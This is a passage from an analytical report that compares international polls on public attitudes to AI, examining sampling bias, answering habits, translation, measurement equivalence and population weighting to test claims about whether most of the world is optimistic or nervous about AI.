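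### Nigeria, depending on the sample

In Nigeria, an online sample and a broader one gave very different results. In September and October 2025, Ipsos interviewed about a thousand adults in each of 21 countries for Google. In the United States it used a panel it had recruited by random sampling. Elsewhere it used ordinary online panels and river sampling, in which a pollster invites people visiting a website or app. Respondents chose one of four answers, ranging from "excited about the possibilities" to "concerned about the risks". In Nigeria 36% chose the most excited answer and 44% the next, and the combined 80% was the highest of any country in the survey.

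Earlier in 2025, only 20% of Nigerians told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI, while 36% felt both equally and 20% gave no answer. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in Central and Western Africa, which includes Nigeria, were slightly more likely to expect AI to harm than to help.

Part of the difference between 80% and 20% comes from the questions, because the Google survey had no middle answer. But even if everyone who told Pew they were equally excited and concerned had picked one of the Google survey's two excited answers, 70% of the Nigerians who answered Pew's question (56 out of every 80) would be on the excited side. That is the highest share the missing middle answer could produce, and it is 10 points below the Google survey's figure.

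The same calculation for other countries in both surveys gives these results:

| Country | Highest share that Pew's answers allow | Excited side in the Google survey |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 80% |
| Mexico | 63% | 69% |
| Italy | 49% | 50% |
| India | 74% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 60% | 45% |
| United States | 49% | 33% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Canada | 55% | 34% |
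| Germany | 71% | 47% |
| Japan | 72% | 44% |

In Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico, the Google survey found more excitement than Pew's sample could have produced even if everyone in the middle group leaned towards excitement. India's figure of 69% is just under that ceiling, and reaching it would require nine in ten of the middle group to lean towards excitement, compared with about six in ten in the United States. Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and India are all middle-income countries. In six of the seven high-income countries, the Google figure is at least 15 points below the ceiling. The exception is Italy, where it is at the ceiling.

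The difference in wording may account for some of the excess, because "possibilities" sounds more inviting than "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life". Opinion may also have shifted in the months between the surveys. But a change of wording would affect Canada as well, so the samples are a better explanation for why the excess appears mainly in poorer countries.

The evidence for Nigeria is more direct. In the Google survey, 88% of Nigerians said they had used an AI tool in the previous twelve months, and 84% had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. In Gallup's survey, conducted at least six months later, about 20% of Nigerians had ever used AI. If Gallup's figure is roughly right, the Google sample over-represented AI users more than fourfold, and non-users made up only 12% of respondents but about 80% of the population. Relative to their numbers in the country, users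 therefore had about thirty times the weight of non-users. Gallup included people aged 15 to 17 and the Google survey did not, but that cannot explain a difference of this size.

Ipsos reports a credibility interval, which it uses in place of a margin of error for online polls. For each country in the Google survey, the interval is 3.8 points, or 5.3 after allowing for weighting. Neither figure includes the possible error from leaving out people who don't use the internet. Google nevertheless concludes that emerging markets "feel the most optimistic about AI". For Nigeria, the survey supports that conclusion only about people who are online, most of whom already use AI.

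### Low income, Asia or internet access

Low income is the weakest of the three explanations for the regional pattern in the Ipsos results. In 2021, people in the poorest regions expected the most harm. Pew's later surveys show less worry in middle-income countries than in high-income ones but no more excitement, and the lack of worry goes together with not having heard of AI. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* cites Pew's correlation of 0.74 (where 1 is a perfect match) between a country's output per person and the share of its people who have heard or read a lot about AI. Such a strong link makes it hard to separate the effects of poverty and knowing little about AI.

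Internet access explains only part of the difference in opinion between regions. If it alone determined opinion, the share of people who expected in 2021 that AI would mostly help would have risen steadily from about 28% in a region with nobody online to 44% in one with everyone online. That relationship predicts 33% for Southern Asia, where Gallup found 31%, and 32% for Central and Western Africa, where it found 30%. But it also predicts 33% for Eastern Africa, where Gallup found 22%. In Eastern Asia the result was 57%, well above the predicted maximum, and in Northern America it was only 33%, although nearly everyone there is online. Internet access does explain why online surveys in poorer countries find so much enthusiasm, because the people they reach are likely to be the most enthusiastic part of the population.

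South Koreans and Chinese people were hopeful about AI in a probability survey before ChatGPT and excited in Ipsos's survey after it, which is good evidence that their optimism is not an artefact of online panels. The evidence for Japan is less clear, because it had the second-widest margin in favour of AI in 2021, but in the Google survey its 44% on the excited side was below the 21-country figure of 53%. Southern and Southeast Asia did not stand out in 2021, and their high places in the Ipsos ranking come largely from samples that Ipsos describes as unrepresentative. People there may have become more enthusiastic since then, but a survey of the connected middle class in Jakarta or Delhi cannot show this for Indonesia or India as a whole.

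The claim about refusal depends most on the people least likely to share in AI's gains, and pollsters know the least about them. In the most recent poll of a probability sample in the poorest countries, which included people who had never heard of AI, more respondents expected harm than help. They answered a question about thinking robots at least a year before ChatGPT came out.

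## Whether the same answer means the same thing in different countries

Even with perfect samples, a poll could show a difference between Indians and Americans who felt the same about AI. Besides their attitudes, people's answers depend on how readily they agree with statements, what seems polite or safe to say, how the translator worded the question, and what they picture when they hear "AI". These influences vary between countries, so the 46-point gap in excitement that Ipsos found between India and the United States may not accurately measure the difference in how people feel.

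### Habits of answering

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It matters for the Ipsos results because respondents answer by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. Researchers detect it by counting people who agree with both a statement and its opposite, or by averaging a country's agreement across many unrelated statements.

Countries differ fairly consistently in acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, describe earlier work in which national levels of acquiescence from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, even though the surveys used different statements and respondents. They also cite a ten-nation comparison that found more acquiescence where national income was low. If that holds more widely,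 agree-or-disagree questions make people in poorer countries look keener on AI than they are.

Income is only part of the explanation. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a 26-country study in which people in Northern and Western Europe agreed less readily than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Of all 26 countries, Japan's respondents were the least inclined to agree and the most inclined to choose the middle of the scale. Chinese respondents agreed at a medium rate, seldom disagreed and avoided the extremes, while Indians and Malaysians showed the opposite pattern on nearly every measure. The Chinese and Indian publics therefore tend to answer survey questions quite differently, even though they look equally excited in the Ipsos survey.

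Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked, depends on the question format as well as the country, so a pollster cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each country. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. When people rated their agreement with statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony and openness to influence. When people judged how much they resembled someone in a short description, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance.

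The habit extends beyond vague matters of opinion, on which people might agree because they have no view. Using data on 152,514 people in 22 countries, He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found response styles in answers to factual questions too. Some researchers do not regard acquiescence as an error. Van Dijk et al. discuss the view that it is part of how people in a country communicate, so correcting for it may remove something real.

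Extreme answering, the habit of choosing "strongly agree" over "somewhat agree", distorts the AI polls less. It affects average scores, but the effect mostly disappears when a pollster combines the two kinds of agreement. A preference for the middle is more of a problem for Pew's question, because some of the 55% of Japanese respondents who said they were equally concerned and excited may have chosen that answer out of habit. Harzing found that asking people to rank options in order of preference eliminated both acquiescence and differences in the use of extremes, while a seven-point scale did very little to reduce acquiescence.

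### Courtesy and caution

Some people give answers they think will please the interviewer or make them look good. Respondents who assume that educated, modern people like AI may say they do too. This tendency should be strongest in face-to-face surveys and weakest in online ones. Ipsos surveys people mostly online but interviews most of its Indian respondents face to face, so the tendency may account for some of the enthusiasm for AI it finds in India.

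Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, can also affect answers given on a screen. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2020) report on a survey that Google and Ipsos carried out in eight countries in 2019. They warn that survey panels in India are known in the industry for an unusually strong form of this bias, and that readers should keep this in mind when interpreting Indian respondents' optimism.

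In China, the government promotes AI as a national goal, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise AI to a stranger or on a website that could identify them. This would raise the share who say they are excited and lower the share who say they are nervous. A list experiment could estimate the effect. Half the respondents would see several harmless statements, the other half would see the same statements plus "AI makes me nervous", and everyone would report only how many they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages would give the share who are nervous, without anyone having to admit it.

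### Translation

A translator has to find words for "excited" and "nervous" that are equally strong and respectable in every language. In its Spanish-language report, Ipsos (2026) introduces both feelings with "me ponen" (roughly "they make me"). That phrase goes naturally with *nervioso*, but *excitado*, the literal equivalent of "excited", can suggest sexual arousal. A translator would normally prefer *emocionado*, which can also mean "moved", or *entusiasmado* ("enthusiastic"). A Mexican might use one of these words for a feeling that an American would not call excitement.

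South Korea shows how much the choice of word could matter. Kelley and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how AI made them feel. Only 6% of South Koreans expressed excitement, the lowest share among the eight countries, but 19% called AI useful, the highest. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, South Koreans were among the most excited publics. They may have become more excited in the seven years between the surveys, or they may agree that AI excites them when asked, even though they would not choose that word themselves.

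Questions on other subjects show that translation can affect answers within a single country. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested a standard life satisfaction scale in six countries where people could answer in more than one language. The language versions were not fully comparable in any of the six countries, although they came close in Canada, China and India. Translation therefore adds some error, but a few poorly matched words are unlikely to account for a 40-point gap.

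### Different pictures of AI, and Gallup's tests

In 2019, people in all eight countries that Kelley and colleagues surveyed often described AI as computers or robots that think, learn or do human work. But South Koreans also often mentioned voice assistants and home automation, and a Brazilian brought up the Boeing 737 Max crashes. Someone thinking of a home assistant may answer differently from someone thinking of an air crash, even if they agree about both.

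Lau and Nugroho report that before its 2026 World Poll, Gallup examined whether people in different countries understood questions about AI the same way. It held 48 cognitive interviews in the United Kingdom, Colombia, South Africa and India in November and December 2025. In a cognitive interview, a respondent answers a draft question, then explains how they understood it and reached their answer. Interviewees in all four countries generally took AI to mean chatbots, and often left out technologies such as search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general.

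Gallup replaced an abstract definition of AI, as enabling computers to do things that usually require human thinking, because it confused people more than it helped them. The new wording lists common uses, such as writing text and making images, and names tools familiar in each country. Varying the examples to keep the meaning the same across countries is sensible as long as the examples are equally attractive. If one country's examples include a popular homework helper and another's include a tool notorious for fake videos, the wording itself could create a difference in attitudes. Kelley and colleagues found in an American pilot survey that people gave similar answers with or without a definition of AI, but that does not show that definitions are harmless in countries where people know less about it.

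Gallup also tested a question on whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. People engaged with it more than with other general questions, but many refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others were confident about their own prospects but worried for other people, or thought AI was dangerous now but might improve. Gallup therefore decided to ask separate yes-or-no questions about being happy, sad, worried and so on. These let people report mixed feelings, but they also allow acquiescence bias, because a person inclined to say yes can say it to every emotion.

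Another concern was that people who had heard of AI but never used it might guess, but many gave reasoned answers. One Indian non-user, for example, explained that AI tools improve when they receive more training data. Gallup calls the result encouraging but is still checking how well non-users understand the questions. Forty-eight interviews, about twelve per country, can reveal a confusing question, but showing that people with the same attitude answer alike in more than 140 countries requires a statistical test.

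### Measurement equivalence

Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question measures the same attitude, on the same scale, in each country. To test for it, researchers ask several questions about one attitude and assume that a person's answer to each is

answer = *τ* + *λ* × attitude + error.

The loading, *λ*, is how much the answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit more favourable. The intercept, *τ*, is the answer to expect from a person whose attitude is at zero. Each question has its own loading and intercept, and researchers check whether these are the same in every country. There are three usual levels:

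1. Configural equivalence, or the same structure: in each country, the same questions belong together as measures of the same attitude.
2. Metric equivalence, or the same loadings: a given change in attitude produces the same change in the answers. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether support for AI rises with education more steeply in one country than in another.
3. Scalar equivalence, or the same intercepts as well: people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

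Comparing national averages requires the third level. Suppose that the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ. The gap between countries 1 and 2 in their average answers is then

(*τ*₁ − *τ*₂) + *λ* × (average attitude in country 1 − average attitude in country 2).

If everyone in country 1 adds half a point to each answer out of politeness, the first term is half a point, and country 1 looks more favorable to AI even when average attitudes in the two countries are identical. Larger samples would measure this misleading gap more precisely but would not remove it.

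Researchers fit the model first with few restrictions, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts, and check whether the fit becomes much worse. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* did this with male and female nurses in Peru. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the model scored 0.999 with few restrictions, 1.000 with equal loadings and 0.995 with equal intercepts, so the scale seems to work alike for both sexes. Researchers can't run this test on a single question, such as "make me excited" or Pew's, because one answer gives no way to separate the intercept from the attitude.

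### Tests of AI attitudes across countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether its questions about military AI measured the same attitudes in different countries. It surveyed 9,000 people online in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. In all nine countries, the answers grouped in the same way (equivalent structure) and were related to the underlying attitudes equally strongly (equivalent loadings). But people with the same attitudes gave the same average ratings across countries (equivalent intercepts) only when the researchers treated support for lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate attitudes. With a single score for all six uses, equal scores in two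 countries did not necessarily mean equal support. The paper therefore compares countries on the two attitudes separately and uses the single score to study what correlates with support.

This result is mildly encouraging because it shows that some AI attitudes are comparable between China and the West once researchers separate them properly. But it concerns weapons and military planning in nine technologically advanced countries, which did not include India, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. It also does not show whether general optimism about AI is comparable anywhere.

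Few studies test whether questions about AI mean the same thing in different countries. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* reviewed 51 studies that developed or adapted scales of attitudes to AI, and only four had samples from more than one country. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found more positive attitudes in Germany than in Serbia, but noted that it had not tested whether its measures were equivalent in the two countries. *Conditional Values* (2026) compared AI attitudes in 24 countries and got nearly the same results after dropping questions that too few people had answered in at least one country, but its analysis does not establish that the questions mean the same thing in every language.

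Established scales on other subjects often fail to measure the same thing in every country. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) re-examined a survey of trust in scientists across dozens of countries and found signs of this problem. People in Finland and Ukraine answered the item about scientists' expertise differently from people elsewhere with similar overall trust. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) recommends using its national scores on social liberalism to rank countries, not to measure how far apart they are. It treats gaps within a country, such as between graduates and school-leavers, as more reliable because both groups answer the same questionnaire. The same should hold for AI, so the finding that less educated people in many countries are more worried about it is safer to rely on than a ranking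 of India against Canada.

### A rough correction

The two Ipsos statements about feelings allow a crude check on acquiescence. One can subtract the percentage who say AI products make them nervous from the percentage who say AI products excite them. If acquiescence adds the same number of points to both, the subtraction cancels it out.

To put the result back on a scale from 0 to 100, assume that without acquiescence everyone would agree with exactly one of the two statements. Corrected excitement is then

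50 + (*E* − *N*) / 2.

In the table, the country average for nervousness is approximate. Americans are more nervous than people in most countries, so 50% is a cautious minimum for them:

| | Excited | Nervous | Difference | Corrected excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | 58% |
| Average country | 51% | about 50% | about 0 | about 50% |
| United States | 33% | at least 50% | −17 or lower | 41% or lower |

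India still leads the United States, but by 16 points or somewhat more instead of 46. Its position near the top is much less secure, because any country whose excited share exceeds its nervous share by more than 16 points overtakes it, even with only 40% excited and 20% nervous. Japan could therefore pass India with a much smaller excited share. China, with 83% excited, would stay ahead of India unless more than 67% of Chinese respondents were nervous.

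The correction probably removes too much, because excitement and nervousness are not true opposites. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) surveyed 3,689 people in Japan and found that positive and negative attitudes to AI formed two separate dimensions. Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and risks separately, since a person can think AI is both very beneficial and very risky. Some of the Indians who told Ipsos they were both excited and nervous meant it, but the correction treats all of them as if they had agreed out of habit.

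Subtraction also fails to remove the effects of courtesy or caution. A Chinese respondent who wants to seem loyal would say they are excited and deny being nervous, which raises *E* and lowers *N*, so subtracting one from the other makes the error larger.

An Ipsos question about advertising provides a second check. In India, 54% of respondents said advertiser influence would make them trust an AI tool's answers more, which looks odd because advertisers have an interest in what the tool recommends. Many respondents may habitually choose the favourable answer, whatever the question. But the attitude could also be real, since some people may take advertising as evidence that a tool belongs to an established company, or may find product recommendations useful. Asking a random half of the sample whether advertiser influence would make them trust the answers *less* would help distinguish these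 explanations. If most people agreed with that version too, habit would be the better explanation.

Even if some Indians give the favourable or agreeing answer to every question, a good deal of excitement remains. These respondents make up at most 54% of the sample, because the other 46% did not give that answer about advertisers. If all 54% answered this way, they would account for 54 of the 79 points of excitement. The remaining 25 points would come from the other 46% of respondents, of whom 54% (25/46) would be excited. That is 21 points above the American figure, without adjusting that figure for Americans who agree with everything.

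### How much of the gap is left

Answers in people's own words give a further check, because there is no statement to agree with. In the 2019 survey, Kelley and colleagues classed 36% of Indian descriptions of AI as excited and 9% as worried, compared with 15% and 30% of American ones. When they asked people who had heard of AI about its long-term effect on society, with balanced answers to choose from, 51% of Indians and 21% of Americans chose "mostly good". These gaps of 21 and 30 points, with the corrected gaps of 16 and 21, suggest that answering habits could account for a third to two-thirds of the 46-point gap.

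The Indian samples in both surveys were also unrepresentative. The 2019 sample came from an online panel and was 70% male, with an average age of 30. By the previous section's rough estimate for Southern Asia, leaving out people without internet access inflates optimism by about 11 points. Subtracting that from the 2019 gaps of 21 and 30 points leaves 10 and 19. This is only an indication, but 10 points is not far above India's 6-point lead over the United States in the share of people who were mainly excited on Pew's question. The same subtraction would not suit the 2026 gaps, because Ipsos reached most of its Indian respondents in person.

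Lower worry in India is harder to dismiss as an effect of how the survey was done. Pew used a broader sample and did not ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, yet Americans were about twice as likely as Indians who gave an answer to be mainly concerned. Indians might have hidden their concern out of courtesy to the interviewer, but then many would probably have said they were mainly excited, and few did.

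In Latin America, acquiescence could explain much more. People in most countries there have a strong tendency to agree with survey statements, and they look optimistic on the Ipsos statements but not on Pew's question. When Brazilians described AI in their own words in 2019, almost as many expressed worry (21%) as excitement (23%). Japan may be the reverse case. Japanese respondents agree so seldom that any agree-or-disagree question is likely to make them look more pessimistic than they are. On Pew's question, the share who were mainly excited was the same in Japan as in India, and the share who were mainly concerned was lower than in the United States.

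The 2021 World Risk Poll asked people to choose between help and harm, so a habit of agreeing with statements cannot explain the optimism it found in China and South Korea. Caution about criticising the government may have raised the Chinese figure, though no poll described here measures by how much. But South Koreans, who can criticise their government freely, were even more hopeful.

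## Counting people instead of countries

Ipsos gives each of its 32 countries equal weight in the average it publishes, regardless of population. Ireland's 5.4 million people count as much as India's 1,477 million, so one Irish person has as much influence on the result as 273 Indians. Ipsos says its average is not a total for the world, but a reader who sees "51% are excited" may well take it to mean half of the world's people.

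### Weighting the Ipsos results

If country 1 has *P*₁ people and *E*₁ per cent of them are excited, and so on for the other countries, the population-weighted result is

(*P*₁*E*₁ + *P*₂*E*₂ + …) / (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + …).

The populations come from World Population Prospects 2024, still the current edition of the UN Population Division's estimates. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* lists the UN's 2026 figures for 194 countries. The table combines these figures with the shares of people who told Ipsos that AI products excite them. The 56% for the last 29 countries is already weighted by population.

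| | People (millions) | Excited | Excited people (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 79% | 1,167 |
| China | 1,413 | 83% | 1,173 |
| United States | 349 | 33% | 115 |
| Other 29 countries | 1,733 | 56% | 968 |
| All 32 countries | 4,972 | 69% | 3,423 |

Counting people instead of countries raises the result from 51% to 69%. Almost all of the rise comes from India and China, which have 58% of the 32 countries' combined population. Without them, the population-weighted result is 52%, almost the same as the country average.

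The claim about refusal mainly concerns non-developer countries, so a fairer test leaves out China and the United States. Among the remaining 3,210 million people, 66.5% are excited about AI, only about two points fewer than when both countries are included. The drop is small because leaving out China alone would lower the share to 63%, but leaving out the United States as well raises it again. In China and the United States combined, 73% of people are excited, so by this count people in developer countries are keener on AI than people elsewhere, although comparing Americans with Indians suggests the reverse.

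Removing India as well lowers the result to 56%. India has 46% of the people in the 30 non-developer countries that Ipsos surveyed, so every 10 points of error in its national figure moves the group's result by 4.6 points. If the other 29 figures are right, India's true figure would have to be below 43% for the excited majority to disappear. The rough correction for acquiescence described earlier lowers India's figure to 58%, still well above that. Applying the same correction to all 30 countries together gives 56%, a much smaller majority than two-thirds.

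Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer interviews. Suppose Ipsos had interviewed the same number of people in every country, about 735. The Indian and Chinese samples would carry 58% of the weight, and all 23,532 interviews would be only as precise as a simple random sample of about 4,000. The margin of error would still be less than 2 points. Bias is a bigger problem, because both samples skew urban and affluent, and weighting magnifies any error this causes.

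### A nervous majority as well

The same calculation for nervousness gives a different pattern:

| Countries counted | People (millions) | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 4,972 | 68.8% | 50.8% |
| Without China and the United States | 3,210 | 66.5% | 54.2% |
| Without India as well | 1,733 | 55.9% | 46.7% |

Weighting by population hardly changes overall nervousness about AI, which is about 50% in the country average. Leaving out China and the United States raises the figure, because only about 45% of their combined population is nervous. Americans are more nervous than most publics, so the Chinese share must be below 45%. A majority of people in the non-developer countries surveyed are nervous, but the share falls below half without India, where 63% are nervous.

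A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that most people in these 30 countries are nervous about AI, and an AI company could say that most are excited. As in India, the two groups must overlap, here by at least 21% of the population. At most 45.8% are excited but not nervous, and at most 33.5% are nervous but not excited, so neither of these smaller groups is a majority.

### The 3.3 billion people outside the survey

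The Ipsos countries have 59.9% of the world's 8,301 million people, a total given in INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute. Nothing in the survey shows what the other 40.1% think. But the reasoning used earlier for people without internet access puts limits on how much they could change the result. If a survey covers a share *c* of the population and finds a result *R*, the result for the whole population must lie between

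*cR* and *cR* + (1 − *c*).

The lower limit is the share of humanity that would be excited if nobody outside the survey were, and the upper limit is the share if everybody outside it were. For excitement, *c* is 0.599 and *R* is 0.688, so between 41% and 81% of humanity is excited about AI products. For nervousness, the limits are 30% and 71%. Both ranges include 50%, so the Ipsos survey cannot show whether most of humanity is excited, or whether most is nervous, without some assumption about the people it left out.

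An excited majority requires only a fairly weak assumption. If the results for the 32 countries are right, 22% of the other 3,329 million people have to be excited. If all 32 results are 10 points too high, that share rises to 37%. For a nervous majority, 49% of the people outside the surveyed countries have to be nervous.

Most of these people live in Africa and Asia:

| Region | People (millions) | Share living in Ipsos countries | People outside them (millions) |
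|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,585 | 4% | 1,519 |
| Asia | 4,863 | 73% | 1,310 |
| Europe | 743 | 58% | 314 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 672 | 75% | 171 |
| Oceania | 47 | 69% | 15 |
| Northern America | 390 | nearly 100% | less than 1 |

South Africa is the only African country in the survey. Ipsos left out Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia, which are among the ten most populous countries in Worldometer's *Most populous countries*. Together, those five have 962 million people, more than twice the population of the 12 European countries in the survey.

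The limited evidence from countries outside the Ipsos survey suggests that the world figure is in the lower half of the range. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, every African region and Southern Asia leaned towards expecting harm from AI, and only 22% of people in Eastern Africa expected it to mostly help. If only 22% of people outside the Ipsos countries were excited about AI, the world figure would be almost exactly half. If half of them were excited, it would be 61%. Excitement that high seems unlikely in Bangladesh, where Gallup found that 64% of people had not heard of AI, although some of them may still say that it excites them to be polite.

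A worldwide figure in the fifties is therefore a reasonable guess if one takes the Ipsos results at face value. That would be a small majority, and a modest overstatement in India and China could eliminate it.

The range would be somewhat narrower if the weights counted only adults. The UN's totals include children, whom Ipsos did not interview. Children make up more of the population in Africa than in Europe, because African women have more children on average (3.89 against 1.41, according to INED). Africa therefore has a smaller share of the world's adults than of its people, and the Ipsos countries have more than 60% of the world's adults. Whether children should count is partly a moral question, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but weighting can't show their opinions because nobody polled them.

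### Two other polls, weighted by population

The World Risk Poll needs much less guesswork, because it covered 121 countries, including many of the poorest. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* gives the results as shares of the world's population, so the 39% to 28% lead for "mostly help" already counts people instead of countries. Women were less hopeful than men, but more of them still expected help (35%) than harm (29%).

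The same press release describes "clear majorities" in low-income regions who expected AI to mostly harm people. Only Eastern Africa had a majority, a slim 51% according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. In Southern Asia and the other three African regions, more people expected harm than help, but fewer than half expected harm.

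The lead for "mostly help" also depends on weighting regions by population. Help led in seven of the poll's fifteen regions, harm led in seven, and the Middle East was tied. If every region counted equally, 35% would expect help and 32% harm, a lead of 3 points instead of 11. Eastern Asia has so many people that its optimism outweighs scepticism elsewhere. Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* found North Americans and Latin Americans the most sceptical in the 2019 wave, but the two groups make up 13% of humanity, less than China alone.

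Optimists had no clear lead in non-developer countries in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation found a near-tie when it left out China, with about a third of people on each side. Leaving out the United States as well would change almost nothing, because Americans were only about a twentieth of the remaining group and answered much like the rest.

Pew publishes medians, but its results can also be weighted by population. Fifteen of the 25 countries in its 2025 survey have nearly nine-tenths of the group's people. Across those fifteen, the weighted results show that 15% of people were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, 29% were more concerned than excited, and 41% felt both equally. The other 15% gave no answer. Including the remaining ten countries could change the first two figures by no more than 3 points, because in all 25 countries excitement was between 9% and 29% and concern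 was between 16% and 50%.

Among these fifteen countries, leaving out the United States lowers the mainly concerned share from 29% to 26%, and leaving out India as well raises it to 34%. The mainly excited share stays at 15% or 16% in all three cases. Including India therefore strengthens the case for world optimism on Pew's question too, but only by lowering the concerned share. Pew did not survey China, and including it might lower that share further.

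### Which people or countries should count

Counting every person equally fits the wording of the claim, which is about most of humanity. It also fits the harm, because a person in Tuvalu and a person in India each have one life to lose, and it is hard to see why either should count for more because of where they live. But a few countries then dominate the result. India and China together have 35% of the world's people, and seven countries have half. Mistakes in a few national surveys can therefore change the estimate of world opinion, while everyone in a small country can object without visibly affecting it.

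Giving every country one vote keeps large countries from outvoting small ones. It is also more relevant to what an international agreement might look like, because states make treaties and each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. And it describes the typical country without depending on two very large ones. But the 98 smallest of the 194 countries on Visic's list, a majority, have only about 290 million people, or 3.5% of humanity, which is roughly the population of Indonesia. If those countries prevailed, the result could be a legitimate decision by states, but it would not show what most people think.

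The Ipsos average doesn't show what such a vote would produce either, because the survey covers only 32 of the 194 countries, mostly large or wealthy ones. By the same reasoning as before, the average for all 194 could be anywhere between 8% and 92%. Polls therefore provide far less information about the average country than about the average person.

The complaint about consent is a reason to count only people in non-developer countries. Americans can vote for politicians who would regulate OpenAI, and they share in the taxes and jobs that AI companies bring. Kenyans have neither advantage. If the objection is that some people impose a risk on others, the opinions that matter most are those of the people it is imposed on, who make up 79% of humanity. But the two groups are less distinct in practice. A Chinese farmer may have no more influence over AI companies than a Kenyan, and a Dutch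 investor may profit from them more than most Americans do. This count also excludes 1.8 billion people who would be just as likely to die in a catastrophe, so it cannot support a conclusion about everyone.

The table shows what each choice implies. The ranges allow for the people or countries that Ipsos did not survey. The other two columns describe only the places that the World Risk Poll and Pew covered, with Pew's median in the middle row:

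| Who counts | Excited (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | Mostly help / mostly harm (World Risk Poll, 2021) | Mainly excited / mainly concerned (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 41–81% | 30–71% | 39% / 28% | 15% / 29% |
| Every country equally | 8–92% | 8–92% | not available | 16% / 34% |
| People in non-developer countries | 33–84% | 27–78% | about a third each | 16% / 26% |

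The claim that "the world majority is optimistic" is best supported when every person counts equally and optimism means agreeing that AI products are exciting. By that measure, it is true of the 32 Ipsos countries and probably, by a small margin, of the world. If optimism means expecting AI to mostly help, only a plurality is optimistic under the same weighting, and that plurality depends on China. If it means being more excited than concerned, no weighting supports the claim. When only non-developer countries are counted, a majority is still excited in those Ipsos surveyed. For that to be true of all people in non-developer countries, 34% of those outside the survey would also have to be excited, compared with 22% when all countries are counted.

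"The world majority is risk-averse" is harder to test, because "risk-averse" can mean anything from feeling nervous to refusing a gamble. If feeling nervous counts, the claim is true of the non-developer countries that Ipsos surveyed, but only because they include India. It is barely true of all 32 countries together, where the nervous share is 50.8%, too close to half to be conclusive. On Pew's question, more people were worried than excited under every count, but the worried were never a majority. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were a majority in Eastern Africa but not worldwide.

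Weighting countries differently can change whether an average passes a threshold, such as 50%, only if the countries fall on different sides of it, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest national results. In Pew's 2025 survey, no country had a majority who were mainly excited about AI or a majority who were mainly concerned, so no weighting of those countries can produce either majority.

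The same is true of the World Risk Poll's question about driverless cars. In every country, fewer than half the people would feel safe in one, so no weighting of countries could produce a majority who would. Worldwide, 65% of people would not feel safe. This is the clearest cautious majority in any of these polls, but the question was only about riding in a car, and the survey included no information about the possible benefits.

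## How opinion has moved since ChatGPT's release

Most of the polls described so far measured opinion at a single point in time. If the enthusiasm they found is fading, they are weak evidence of what people would accept in a few years. Ipsos has asked its questions in five waves, one before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and four since. Nervousness rose sharply between the first and second waves and has changed little since.

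### A jump, then a standstill

Ipsos interviewed 19,504 adults in 28 countries for its first wave between 19 November and 3 December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, according to its *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*. Ipsos calls this the 2022 wave, after the year of the report. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in the average country, 39% said that AI products made them nervous and 52% saw more benefits than drawbacks. By the next wave, in May and June 2023, the average share who said they were nervous had risen to 52%.

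Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) also reports that nervousness rose in all 24 countries that took part both times, by 12 points on average. The rise ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 24 points in Italy, where the share of people who were nervous went from 26% to 50%.

Belief in AI's benefits also rose over the same period, but by much less. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 3 points on average, by 8 in Great Britain and by 10 in Japan and the Netherlands. ChatGPT seems to have increased both enthusiasm and worry about AI.

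A year later, Ipsos (2024) found very little change and offered two explanations. Worry might have peaked because people were getting used to AI, or it might have paused until AI reached more of their work and private lives. In 2026 Ipsos still said attitudes had not shifted much since the jump, and that opinions were changing more slowly than the technology. In a survey Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025, 58% chose advancing science through AI and 41% chose protecting industries through regulation when asked to pick between the two, much as in earlier waves.

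### Keeping the countries the same

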